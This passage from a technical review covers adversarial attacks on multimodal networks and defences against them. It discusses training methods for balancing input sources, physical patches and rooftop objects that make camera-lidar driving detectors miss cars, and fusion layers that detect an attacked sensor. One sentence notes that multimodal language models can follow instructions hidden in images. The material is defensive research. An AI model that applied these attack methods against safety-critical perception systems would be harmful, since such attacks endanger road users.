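Adversarial training could in principle correct the imbalance by itself, because an attack on sound makes the prediction wrong again and restores the error signal for the video branch. In this experiment, however, MMAT more than tripled accuracy under sound attacks, while accuracy without sound rose only from 23.0% to 26.2%. MMAT apparently made the sound branch harder to attack without improving the video branch much.

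Adding CRMT raised accuracy without sound to 62.6%. The combined network did better without sound than without video, yet sound attacks still did far more damage than video attacks, so reliance on sound can't fully explain the difference. The researchers' measurements on an ordinary network also indicate that sound is the more fragile source. Giving both attacks the same budget may matter too, since a perturbation of length 1 need not be equally severe for sound and for video frames.

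The benefit also varied widely between datasets. The next table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD attacks on both sources at once, with a budget of 0.5. UCF101 combines video frames with optical flow, and the other two combine video with sound.

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.8 | 43.1 | 5.6 |
| Gradient-Blending | 34.4 | 20.5 | 17.4 |
| OGM | 27.0 | 37.7 | 6.9 |
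| PMR | 33.1 | 29.2 | 5.9 |
| MMAT | 50.7 | 59.8 | 40.9 |
| CRMT | 46.8 | 43.3 | 12.4 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 60.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |

CRMT improved on adversarial training by 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds, but by only 0.4 on UCF101 and 0.5 on VGGSound. Balancing the branches for clean accuracy doesn't reliably protect against attacks. Without adversarial training, the three methods designed only for balance all reduced robustness on UCF101. Gradient-Blending more than halved robustness there while raising clean accuracy from 74.2% to 78.4%.

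The gains were also small in networks that lack the separate branches the bound assumes. In a network whose branches exchange information midway, CRMT raised accuracy under PGD on Kinetics-Sounds from 32.05% to 33.58%. In a transformer where sound and video influence each other throughout, the researchers used only the first step, and accuracy on VGGSound rose from 32.6% to 34.0%.

### VARMAT, step by step

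Zhang and colleagues' method, VARMAT, acts on each source's sensitivity to attack rather than strengthening the weaker branch. It starts from the vulnerability estimate introduced earlier, which multiplies gradient size by feature size. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises when the features change, and the feature size determines how far an attacker with a proportional budget can move them. Both come from one forward and one backward pass.

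Suppose the vulnerabilities are 6 for video, 2 for text and 2 for sound. An attack that divides its budget equally raises the loss by about $3.3\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the attack strength. Zhang and colleagues' reallocated attack converts the vulnerabilities into shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, then applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. At the temperature of 0.5 used in their tests, video gets 53% of the budget and the other sources get 24% each, which raises the loss by about $4.1\lambda$. Putting the whole budget on video would raise it by $6\lambda$.

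VARMAT does not train on this reallocated attack. Each training step with FGSM-RS, the one-step method that starts from a random perturbation, works as follows:

1. Encode the sources and give each one an equal share of the perturbation budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the clean loss with respect to each source's features.
3. Perturb the features of all the sources with a one-step attack.
4. Update the network on the attacked loss plus a penalty, $\beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|_F$, computed from the clean gradients.

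The coefficient $\beta$ was 1,000 for CMU-MOSEI and 50 for the other two datasets. The penalty leaves out feature size because the network could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking all its features.

### Results on three datasets

The next table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD at strength 0.5, before and after adding the penalty to joint training. An example counts towards accuracy under attack only if the network classifies it correctly both with and without the attack. UR-FUNNY is a humour-detection dataset with video, text and sound, and AVMNIST pairs images of digits with spoken digits.

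| Base method | CMU-MOSEI, clean | CMU-MOSEI, attacked | UR-FUNNY, clean | UR-FUNNY, attacked | AVMNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 78.83 → 79.15 | 55.76 → 68.49 | 65.69 → 63.80 | 40.45 → 56.43 | 1.78 → 3.08 |
| FGSM-EP | 79.09 → 78.07 | 63.77 → 68.58 | 64.27 → 62.76 | 49.43 → 57.18 | 0.35 → 11.08 |
| FGSM-MEP | 78.70 → 79.30 | 63.79 → 67.46 | 63.80 → 63.33 | 46.50 → 54.25 | 1.22 → 4.50 |
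| FGSM-PCO | 79.26 → 78.72 | 61.73 → 65.58 | 62.48 → 63.89 | 41.21 → 59.55 | 1.17 → 5.70 |

Robustness improved in every case. On CMU-MOSEI, the gain was 12.73 points with FGSM-RS, the weakest baseline, and about 4 to 5 points with the others. At strength 0.2, where the baselines were already above 71%, the gains were 1.1 to 3.6 points. The abstract's figures of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 points are the largest gains on each dataset across all base methods and attacks.

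Clean accuracy fell with three of the four methods on UR-FUNNY, by up to 1.9 points. On AVMNIST it fell from 67.72% to 62.16% with FGSM-EP and from 68.10% to 66.76% with FGSM-PCO. FGSM-EP also gave the best robust accuracy on that dataset, 11.08%, which is about the same as guessing among ten digits. VARMAT therefore didn't make any AVMNIST network usefully robust at this strength.

In the video-only runs reported earlier, which left out the penalty, three base methods scored 1.0 to 3.9 points below their own joint-training baselines. FGSM-PCO scored 3.25 points above its baseline and only 0.6 points below VARMAT. This is surprising because the test also attacked text and sound.

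### Did the penalty balance the sources?

If VARMAT had made the sources equally vulnerable, an attacker would gain little by reallocating the budget among them. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the reallocated PGD attack removed than ordinary PGD on CMU-MOSEI at strength 0.5.

| Base method | Without the penalty | With VARMAT |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 0.64 | 3.58 |
| FGSM-EP | 4.91 | 3.58 |
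| FGSM-MEP | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| FGSM-PCO | 8.10 | 7.43 |

The advantage of reallocation shrank with three methods but grew with FGSM-RS, where VARMAT gave its largest improvement, so that improvement must come largely from lower overall sensitivity. This fits the weakness of a plain sum of gradient sizes noted earlier. Summing the squared sizes instead would penalize the most sensitive source more heavily.

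The test strengths also make the gains hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained at strength 0.01 and tested at 0.2 and 0.5, 20 and 50 times stronger. Because the training budget is divided among the sources, training attacks could change each of three sources by only a third of a per cent of its size. If the test budget is divided in the same way, attacks at strength 0.5 can change each source by a sixth of its size. The results show that VARMAT extrapolates better than the baselines from tiny training perturbations to large ones, but not that it would beat joint training that used perturbations as large as those in the test.

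A greater concern is that all these attacks change features. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalizing the full product of gradient size and feature size, a method they call a trap. Under a PGD attack on the features at strength 0.5, this method appeared to be the best, with accuracy between 72.80% and 75.83%. They then attacked the inputs at strength 0.1.

| Penalty | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
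|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size × feature size | 7.15 | 29.51 | 13.74 | 2.76 |
| Gradient size only (VARMAT) | 9.58 | 50.03 | 39.33 | 53.67 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first penalty overfits to the feature attack. VARMAT did better, but with FGSM-RS its score fell from 68.49% under the feature attack to 9.58% under the input attack. They note that their input attack may produce values outside the natural range, so it may be harsher than a realistic one. The comparison also leaves out joint training without a penalty, so it does not show that VARMAT improves robustness to attacks on the input.

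### When one source holds most of the information

Balancing assumes that the neglected source contains useful information. *Diagnosing and Re-learning for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) argues that some sources contain little information about the label and a lot of noise, and that pushing the network to learn from them is counterproductive. Balancing can also harm the stronger source, as on Kinetics-Sounds, where several balancing methods improved the fused prediction but left the sound branch worse than after ordinary joint training. The paper's method checks how well each branch has learned and partly resets its encoder, with a larger reset for well-learned sources. For an uninformative source, the reset is meant to keep the encoder from memorising noise.

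Huang and colleagues' theory also suggests that balancing the sources matters less when one is much stronger. If that source has few unclear examples and usually wins the competition, a jointly trained network already performs nearly as well as the best single-source network. An attack on the strong source could still easily fool this network, and the weak source would not provide good evidence to correct the error. The trainer then has to make the strong branch harder to attack.

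Zequn Yang and colleagues tested CRMT on Food101, which pairs pictures of food with text. The ordinary network relied almost entirely on the text. Its accuracy was 82.18% with both sources, 78.31% without the image, and only 4.97% without the text. CRMT raised accuracy without the text to 7.59%, but accuracy without the image fell slightly, to 77.79%. Yang and colleagues attribute this fall to the large difference in performance between text and images. Under PGD attacks on the image, CRMT raised accuracy only from 72.81% to 73.13%.

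The researchers attacked only the image, because their methods need inputs that can change in small steps, so they did not test robustness to attacks on text, the favoured source. The low accuracy without text may also mean that the image branch remained undertrained, not that the pictures contain little information, since a picture of a dish should often be enough to identify it. Training a network only on the pictures would help to separate these two explanations. High accuracy would mean that the pictures held information that balancing could still recover, while low accuracy would suggest that text does hold most of the information.

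Two methods extend the work on imbalance to related problems. When some sources are missing more often than others, the seldom available ones get fewer updates and fall further behind, so *BALM* (2026) adjusts features and gradients to compensate. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) tries to identify the favoured source during training from the balance of low and high frequencies in the features. Its hypothesis is that networks rely more on sources rich in low frequencies, which carry broad structure.

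The favoured source may not be the only one that needs protection. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise states that attacks on a dominant source can disproportionately affect language models that accept several kinds of input. It also warns that such a model may fail to check misleading content in a secondary source against its main one. A source with little weight can do little harm in the additive networks above, but a language model can follow an instruction hidden in an image even if it normally relies on text.

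## What has adversarial training achieved for camera and lidar 3D detectors?

In current camera and lidar detectors, the camera adds little accuracy, but an attacker can still exploit it. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, compiled scores for several detectors with one sensor or both. BEVFusion-PKU, for example, has a mean average precision (mAP, the average precision averaged over object classes) of 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 with lidar alone and 0.227 with cameras alone. Yet a printed patch that only the camera detects makes BEVFusion-PKU miss most of the objects nearby.

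Few researchers have trained 3D fusion detectors against attacks on a single input source. Wang and colleagues did this with AVOD, and two other studies did it in 2021. In both 2021 studies, the training made attacks succeed less often, but the detectors were older than BEVFusion.

### From pixels to a map

Many current detectors divide the ground around the car into a grid seen from above and store a list of features for each cell. Lidar points are easy to place in this grid because each has measured coordinates. The detector sorts the points into small boxes called voxels or full-height columns called pillars, and an encoder summarises the contents of each.

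A camera pixel gives an object's direction but not its distance. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, describe two ways to handle the missing distance. BEVFusion estimates depth from the image, uses it to spread the image features through 3D space, and merges the resulting camera grid with the lidar grid. A final network then outputs bounding boxes. In BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, each cell of a bird's-eye-view grid collects features from the relevant parts of the images using learned weights.

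Suppose an image feature indicates a car, and the depth estimate puts 80% of its weight at 20 metres and 10% each at 10 and 30 metres. An attack on the pixels can do three kinds of damage:

- It can weaken the feature, so that the cell at 20 metres holds less evidence of a car and the box's score may drop below the detection threshold.
- It can shift the depth weights towards 30 metres, which moves the evidence ten metres further along the same line of sight.
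- It can produce the same feature on an empty stretch of road, where a false box may then appear.

The lidar features stay correct in all three cases. Whether the box changes depends on how the later layers combine the two grids.

Zhu and colleagues found that the grid itself adds to the vulnerability. They compared BEVFormer with DETR3D, a camera-only detector with the same type of image encoder but no grid. A PGD attack changed the encoder's features by almost the same amount in both detectors, but BEVFormer lost more accuracy. With pixel changes of at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, its mAP fell from 37.0 to 6.3. In the one example they visualised, the attack produced strong features in empty cells, and BEVFormer then predicted many false boxes.

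### Why training attacks are hard to generate

Gradients cannot pass through the step that sorts points into voxels, because it rounds their positions. With cells 10 centimetres wide, points at 10.04 and 10.06 metres fall into the same cell, while a point at 10.11 metres falls into the next. The gradient at 10.04 metres contains no information about the effect of crossing that boundary. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore used gradients to optimise an object's colours but chose its shape from a list of candidates. An attack that tests many candidates is too slow to repeat at every training step.

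The changes to the lidar data must also be physically possible. A lidar sends pulses in fixed directions, so an object can change how far a pulse travels but not its direction, and it hides whatever is behind it. An attack that shifts each point freely, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, can produce point clouds that no real object would cause.

Some detectors combine several lidar sweeps. BEVFusion uses nine earlier sweeps and DeepInteraction, another fusion detector, uses ten. The car moves between sweeps, so each one hits the object from a different position. Cui and colleagues therefore generated the object's points separately for every sweep. This attack lowered BEVFusion's confidence in the object by 0.263, compared with 0.136 when they inserted the object into only the latest sweep. The second drop was smaller partly because BEVFusion's confidence in the harmless version was already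 lower.

If an object has an unusual shape, the camera and lidar must both register that shape in the same place. Tu and colleagues criticise attacks that perturb the two inputs independently, because the resulting objects may be impossible to build. This matters most for joint training, where an inconsistent attack would train the detector on scenes that cannot occur. A flat patch avoids the problem because it changes the image but barely alters the lidar points.

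Finally, realistic attacks take a long time to compute. Cheng and colleagues needed about 3.1 hours on one graphics processor for each patch. Generating a new patch for each of 1,000 training steps would take 129 days.

### A rooftop object that hides cars

Tu and colleagues attacked MMF, a detector that projects image features into 3D and fuses them with lidar features. Their attack places a textured object on a car's roof. The object starts as a sphere made of 320 triangles, and each corner may move up to 0.8 metres from the centre along either horizontal axis and 0.5 metres vertically. They optimised a single object to work on every vehicle in a dataset.

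At each step, a simulator traces the lidar beams to the object and renders it in the camera image, then removes any points or pixels that would be hidden. Both renderings are differentiable, so the gradient of the attack loss reaches the object's shape and colours. To hide the car, the attack minimises

$$L_{\text{miss}} = -\sum_b \mathrm{IoU}(b, b^*)\, \log(1 - s_b),$$

where $b^*$ is the car's true box, $b$ runs over the predicted boxes that overlap it, IoU is intersection over union and $s_b$ is the detector's confidence in box $b$. A box with confidence 0.9 contributes 2.3 times its overlap, while one with confidence 0.1 contributes only 0.1 times its overlap. A second term raises the confidence of boxes that do not overlap any real object.

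The table shows how often, in per cent, the attack succeeded in hiding the car or creating a false box. XENITH is a dataset that self-driving cars recorded in North American cities.

| Detector | Object optimised against | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 33.23 | 32.60 |
| Fusion | Nothing (random object) | 7.64 | 9.17 |
| Fusion | Lidar branch | 10.11 | 15.33 |
| Fusion | Image branch | 28.43 | 49.59 |
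| Fusion | Both branches | 34.68 | 49.76 |

The image branch was clearly weaker. Adding a camera made the detector much harder to fool through the lidar, but on XENITH it also allowed an attack that succeeded more often than the attack on the lidar-only detector.

Tu and colleagues rendered the object in both the image and the lidar data even when they optimised it against one branch, so these are not strictly single-source attacks. The attacker also had more freedom with the image, because the object's colours could take any value while its size limited the change to the lidar data.

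### What the training fixed

Tu and colleagues found it impractical to build a new object at every training step, so they used free adversarial training, which keeps one attack and continues to improve it while the network learns. They updated the object five times for each update of the detector. The detector was therefore trained against an object that changed gradually, which may be a weaker test than a new object optimised from the start against each version of the network.

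They also tried feature denoising, which adds layers to the image encoder that replace each feature with a weighted average of features from across the image. This smooths out isolated false activations. For comparison, they tested JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from the image before detection. The table gives attack success rates on XENITH as percentages.

| Defence | Car missed | Car missed or false box |
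|---|---|---|
| None | 43.15 | 49.76 |
| JPEG compression | 43.19 | 49.60 |
| Adversarial training | 7.83 | 14.97 |
| Adversarial training and feature denoising | 3.57 | 10.82 |

Adversarial training only slightly reduced MMF's accuracy on clean data. Average precision was 84.64% without a defence, about half a point lower after adversarial training, and 83.97% with denoising as well. Wang and colleagues' early-fusion detector lost far more of its clean accuracy when trained on attacks that could change the whole image. The two detectors are too different to compare directly, but MMF could probably learn to resist the rooftop object without giving up much useful image information, because the object covers only a small part of the scene.

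The full defence reduced missed cars by 92% but false boxes by only about a third, from 11.77% to 7.53%. Many of the false boxes appeared far behind the object. Tu and colleagues attribute these distant boxes to errors in matching pixels to lidar points. Two things that are far apart in 3D can be next to each other in the image, so an error of a few pixels can attach the object's features to a distant lidar point.

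Tu and colleagues give two causes for such errors. Each image feature draws on a wide area of pixels, so the object influences features beyond its own outline. The sensors also record at slightly different times, because the lidar rotates while the camera captures the whole image at once, and the car moves in between. Adversarial training adjusts the network's weights but does not correct this mismatch. They recommend fusion layers that use geometry and timing to match pixels to points.

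The object optimised against the image branch alone was almost as harmful as the one optimised against both branches, so the training probably protected mainly the image branch.

### Training against camera-only attacks

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked AVOD by altering the image but not the lidar points. Attacks that made a detected object disappear succeeded on 94% of vehicles, and spoofing attacks, which created an object that was not there, succeeded on 89%.

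AVOD nevertheless relies mostly on lidar. When Park and colleagues paired images with lidar data from different scenes, the detector still found 91% of the objects in the lidar scene. Making it detect a fake object also took pixel changes more than four times as large as hiding a real one, which makes sense if the detector needs lidar evidence to accept a new object. They conclude that the image is not the main basis for detection but can still override it.

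They then tried several defences. One of them, "worst-source noise training", is Kim and Ghosh's method, tested with and without their latent ensemble layer. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent.

| Defence | Disappearance | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 89 |
| Training on fog, snow and other distortions | 92 | 85 |
| Worst-source noise training | 87 | 81 |
| Worst-source noise training, latent ensemble layer | 80 | 39 |
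| Adversarial training | 63 | 51 |

Adversarial training helped most against disappearance attacks, but these still succeeded on nearly two-thirds of vehicles. Noise training with the new fusion layer did better against spoofing, so how a network fuses its sources can matter as much as which attack it is trained on. Park and colleagues did not combine that layer with adversarial training. They report that adversarial training and noise training both lowered average precision on clean data, but not by how much.

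The success rates are also hard to compare with robust accuracy in other studies. The attack penalises large pixel changes but sets no fixed limit, so a trained detector might have forced the attacker to make much larger changes without lowering the success rate. Park and colleagues did not test the trained detector against lidar attacks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training against camera attacks made AVOD more vulnerable to lidar attacks.

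### Camera patches against current detectors

Cheng and colleagues tested six newer fusion detectors on nuScenes, a driving dataset with six cameras and a rooftop lidar. They first searched for the parts of the image where a perturbation does the most harm. These sensitive areas covered the whole scene in two detectors that different groups, PKU and MIT, both named BEVFusion. In the other four detectors, they lay mainly on the objects.

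The researchers then designed two patches. One measures 2 by 2.5 metres, lies on the road and is meant to hide everything nearby. The other covers one square metre of the back of a vehicle and is meant to hide only that vehicle. The table shows mAP before and after adding the road patch, and the detector's confidence in the target vehicle before and after adding the vehicle patch.

| Detector | Road patch: mAP | Vehicle patch: confidence |
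|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |

The road patch worked only against the BEVFusion detectors, while the vehicle patch worked against all six. The road results come from a single scene in which the car waited at a traffic light, with half the frames used to make the patch and the other half to test it. A larger road patch cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 71% from 8.5 metres away but by only 9% from 9.5 metres.

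Cheng and colleagues also printed a road patch, photographed it in a street with three pedestrians, and combined the photographs with matching lidar data from nuScenes. BEVFusion-PKU's average confidence score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

The researchers tested only one defence, a different image encoder. The BEVFusion detectors use a Swin Transformer, which combines information from distant parts of an image, while most of the others use a ResNet, which works more locally. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, its sensitive areas became more concentrated on objects. They recommend this change but do not report how well the retrained detector withstood a patch. At best, the change would stop the road attack, because detectors with ResNet encoders still failed when the patch was on the vehicle.

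Zhu and colleagues attribute BEVFusion's weakness to how early it uses image features. BEVFusion uses them to propose objects, whereas TransFusion proposes objects from lidar alone and adds image features later. When patches covered 10% of every object's box in the image, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5 to 29.1 and TransFusion's from 67.2 to 46.5. Under lidar-only attacks, BEVFusion was the more robust of the two. However, TransFusion had the largest drop of the six detectors under Cheng and colleagues' vehicle patch, so using image features late does not protect a detector against every camera attack.

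Another possible defence is to compare the sensors and raise an alarm when they disagree. Zhou and colleagues recommend that fusion systems monitor this agreement and estimate how reliable each sensor is. Cheng and colleagues object that, even after an alarm, the system may be unable to determine which sensor to trust.

### The weaker sensor varies between detectors

To attack the weaker branch, a trainer must first identify it. Cui and colleagues tested which branch was weaker by inserting a traffic cone into nuScenes scenes. They could change its colours by up to 40% of the full range and move its surface by up to 10 centimetres. They then showed the adversarial cone to one sensor at a time and the original cone to the other. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the cone.

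| Camera | Lidar | BEVFusion-MIT | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Adversarial | Original | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Original | Adversarial | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.180 | 0.017 |

The camera was the more vulnerable source for DeepInteraction, where the adversarial image alone cut confidence by 91%. For BEVFusion it was the lidar, where the attack cut confidence by 46%, compared with 16% for the camera. With these attacks, worst-source training would begin with camera updates for DeepInteraction and lidar updates for BEVFusion. Per-branch training on the camera would leave BEVFusion's more vulnerable branch without adversarial training, although Tu and colleagues' results seem to favor that choice.

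BEVFusion's result also differs from Cheng and colleagues' finding that a camera patch disrupted the same detector across a whole scene. The patch covered five square metres of road and could take any colour, while the cone was small and could be changed only in limited ways. Which source is weaker therefore depends on the attack as well as the network. The lidar figures may understate the danger, because Cui and colleagues chose the cone's shape from a limited set of candidates.

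### What single-sensor detectors suggest for each branch

Some researchers have adversarially trained detectors that use only cameras or only lidar. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes a painted pattern that makes camera-only detectors misplace or miss a vehicle. Fine-tuning the detectors on 500 camouflaged examples restored much of their performance against the same camouflage.

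The gains from adversarial training may not extend to attacks not used in training. *SABER* (2025) replaced 10% of the training data for BEVDet, a camera-only detector, with images altered by 20-step PGD and fine-tuned the detector for two epochs. Detection still deteriorated substantially when a 3D adversarial object was inserted into the scenes, even though the object had been optimised against the original detector. Optimising it against the fine-tuned detector would probably have done more damage.

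In both studies the researchers generated the attacked images in advance, so the results are only weak evidence against full adversarial training. The results suggest that a camera branch trained on small pixel changes may remain vulnerable to physical objects. Taking a robust image encoder from another network may also not be enough, since Zhu and colleagues traced much of BEVFormer's weakness to the steps after the encoder.

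For lidar, *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) adapted three kinds of attack to 3D detection and tested defences on KITTI and Waymo. Simple transformations such as flipping the point cloud helped little once the attacker knew about them. The study instead proposes a form of adversarial training that balances robustness against clean accuracy, so protecting a lidar branch may also reduce accuracy on clean data.

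*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that recent lidar detectors are as vulnerable as older ones, and that large voxel-based detectors are more vulnerable than pillar-based ones to structured changes in point coordinates. Fusion detectors often use voxel-based lidar encoders, so they could have the same weakness. Camera features might compensate for it, as they seem to have done in Tu and colleagues' fusion detector, but adversarial training of the camera branch could reduce that benefit if it made the image features less informative.

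Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that adversarially trained BEVFusion, TransFusion or DeepInteraction, though they may have missed work published only elsewhere. Recent work on robust fusion often addresses faults rather than attacks. For example, *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) is designed for corrupted data from cameras, lidar or both. There is thus no measurement of how much adversarial training would help the detectors that Cheng and Cui and their colleagues successfully attacked, or of whether protecting one sensor would make the other more vulnerable.

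## Can training only the fusion layers be enough?

Training a whole fusion network on attacked inputs takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In their 2021 study of single-source attacks, Yang and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by training the encoders on clean data, freezing them, and then using attacked inputs to train only the layers that combine the sources. The frozen encoders remain vulnerable to attack, so the fusion layers have to detect the attacked source's features and discard them.

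### Finding the odd one out

The design adds a small odd-one-out network, $o$, that compares the features $z_1, \dots, z_k$ of all the sources and outputs $k+1$ probabilities. The first $k$ are the probabilities that each source is under attack, and the last is the probability that none is. Training $o$ requires no manual labeling, because the training procedure determines which source is attacked.

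The new fusion layer contains $k+1$ small networks. Network $e_i$ combines the features of every source except $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ combines them all. The layer outputs their weighted average:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i\, e_i(z).$$

Suppose a detector has a camera, a lidar and a stereo depth map, and the odd-one-out network outputs 0.90 for the camera, 0.03 for the lidar, 0.02 for the stereo map and 0.05 for "no attack". The small network that leaves out the camera gets 90% of the weight. The other three small networks use the camera features, so a camera attack still affects the output through their combined 10%. If the attack shifts each of their outputs by 20 units, the fused features move by 2. An attacker who also fools the odd-one-out network regains full influence.

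### One training step

Algorithm 1 in the paper is a form of summed single-source training. Each update works as follows:

1. Encode a clean example. Add the task loss and the odd-one-out network's loss for the answer "no attack".
2. Attack source 1 against the whole current network, including the odd-one-out network. Encode the attacked input and combine its features with the clean features of the other sources.
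3. Add the task loss on this mixture and the odd-one-out network's loss for the answer "source 1".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining source, always starting from the clean example.
5. Update the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers on the total. The encoders do not change.

With $\tilde h$ for the layers from the fusion point to the prediction, and $z_i^*$ for the features of the attacked input, the total is

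$$\ell = L\big(\tilde h(z), y\big) - \log o(z)_{k+1} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[L\big(\tilde h(z_i^*, z_{-i}), y\big) - \log o(z_i^*, z_{-i})_i\Big].$$

For example, suppose the task loss is 0.3 on clean data and 0.5, 0.6 and 1.1 under attacks on the first, second and third sources. Suppose also that the odd-one-out network gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on clean data and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 under the same attacks. Its losses are then 0.22, 0.11, 0.36 and 0.69, and the task and odd-one-out losses add up to 3.88. The attack on the third source contributes 1.79 of this, so a badly defended source has a large influence on the update even though the algorithm never selects the worst one explicitly.

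### Results on kitchen videos and street scenes

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with three sources each. In EPIC-Kitchens, which has 39,596 clips filmed from the cook's point of view, the network uses video frames, motion (optical flow) and sound to label each action with one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. In KITTI, it draws 2D boxes on the camera image, using the image, a lidar depth map and a depth map estimated from a stereo pair of cameras. In CMU-MOSI, it judges the sentiment of film reviews.

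Two defended baselines adapt earlier methods for handling noisy sensors. One trains alternately on clean data and on attacks against each source, as Kim and Ghosh proposed, and fuses the features by concatenating them and passing them through a linear network. The other also trains on clean and attacked data, but multiplies each source's features by a learned gate before fusing them. The "oracle" is a set of networks that each use only two sources. For every attack, the researchers picked the network that lacks the attacked source, as if the defender always knew which source was under attack.

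The first table shows the percentage of EPIC-Kitchens actions that each network identified correctly.

| Network | Clean | Video attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, no defence | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Averaged outputs, no defence | 27.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Alternating training | 30.5 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Gated fusion | 30.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
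| Odd-one-out | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Oracle | – | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |

The second table gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty on KITTI.

| Network | Clean | Camera attacked | Lidar attacked | Stereo attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, no defence | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Averaged features, no defence | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Alternating training | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
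| Gated fusion | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Oracle | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The method came close to the oracle on KITTI, where any two sources are enough to detect nearly every car. On EPIC-Kitchens, even the oracle loses 8.3 points without the video frames, because they contain information about objects that motion and sound lack. A fusion layer that discards an attacked source cannot recover this information, and recovering it would require a more robust video encoder.

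The KITTI result also assumes that an attack on the colour image leaves the stereo depth map clean. But that map comes from camera images too, probably including the same one. Someone who altered the real camera's image could therefore corrupt two of the three sources, and the lidar would look like the outlier.

### What did the baselines train?

Alternating training did surprisingly badly on KITTI cars. It scored below 10 under every attack, lost 22 points on clean data and was less robust to camera attacks than the undefended networks. On pedestrians and cyclists it scored 14 to 25 under attack, which was better but still far below gated fusion.

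One possible reason is that its encoders were frozen as well. In Kim and Ghosh's noise experiments, full training beat fusion-only training, and alternating training performed worst when only the fusion layers were trained and the features were concatenated. Yang and colleagues write that they trained each baseline "with their fusion layer" on attacked data, which could mean that they updated only this layer or the whole network. The training details in Yang, Lin and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* cover their own method and don't show which. On EPIC-Kitchens the baselines kept all their clean accuracy, as one would expect if the encoders were frozen, but on KITTI they did not.

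If every encoder was frozen, the tables compare three ways of designing and training a fusion layer, and the odd-one-out design performed best. The tables would then contain no evidence on the central claim that training only the fusion layers is enough, because no network in them had a robust encoder.

### Detection does most of the work

The odd-one-out network identified the attacked source far more often than the 25% expected from guessing. The table shows its percentage accuracy for each source, in the order listed in the last column.

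| Task | Clean | First source attacked | Second | Third | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | 66.8 | 73.4 | 88.6 | 84.7 | Video, motion, sound |
| KITTI | 96.2 | 93.5 | 98.2 | 98.0 | Camera, lidar, stereo |
| CMU-MOSI | 94.8 | 95.3 | 91.2 | 86.4 | Sound, video, text |

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy. On KITTI, a detector using any one source finds cars with an average precision of at least 87.0, compared with 93.5 using all three. Kitchen sounds and movements overlap much less, so they may disagree even when neither has been attacked. The odd-one-out network raised a false alarm on a third of the clean kitchen clips, though this didn't lower clean accuracy.

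Yang and colleagues ran an ablation with a random odd-one-out network, which separates the effect of adversarially training the fusion layers from that of detection. Accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens actions was 0.0% under every attack, and precision on KITTI cars was between 1.1 and 17.9. On these two tasks, training the fusion layers on attacks achieved little unless the network could identify which source to ignore.

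The results differ on CMU-MOSI, where the random network was slightly more accurate than the trained one under sound attacks (74.5% versus 73.2%) but less accurate under video attacks (61.7% versus 69.9%) and text attacks (63.0% versus 66.1%). Sound adds only about one point of clean accuracy on this task, so the fusion layers could have learned to always give it little weight.

### Comparison with full adversarial training

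Yang and colleagues conclude that their method avoids the drawbacks of end-to-end adversarial training, which also updates the encoders. None of their main results tables includes a network trained end to end. The supplement has one comparison, on CMU-MOSI, in which PGD was used to attack the sound and video, and one word per sentence was replaced in the text. The table shows the percentage of review segments that each network correctly classified as positive or negative.

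| Network | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, no defence | 79.8 | 56.9 | 51.2 | 39.5 |
| Gated fusion | 78.8 | 69.3 | 64.2 | 59.4 |
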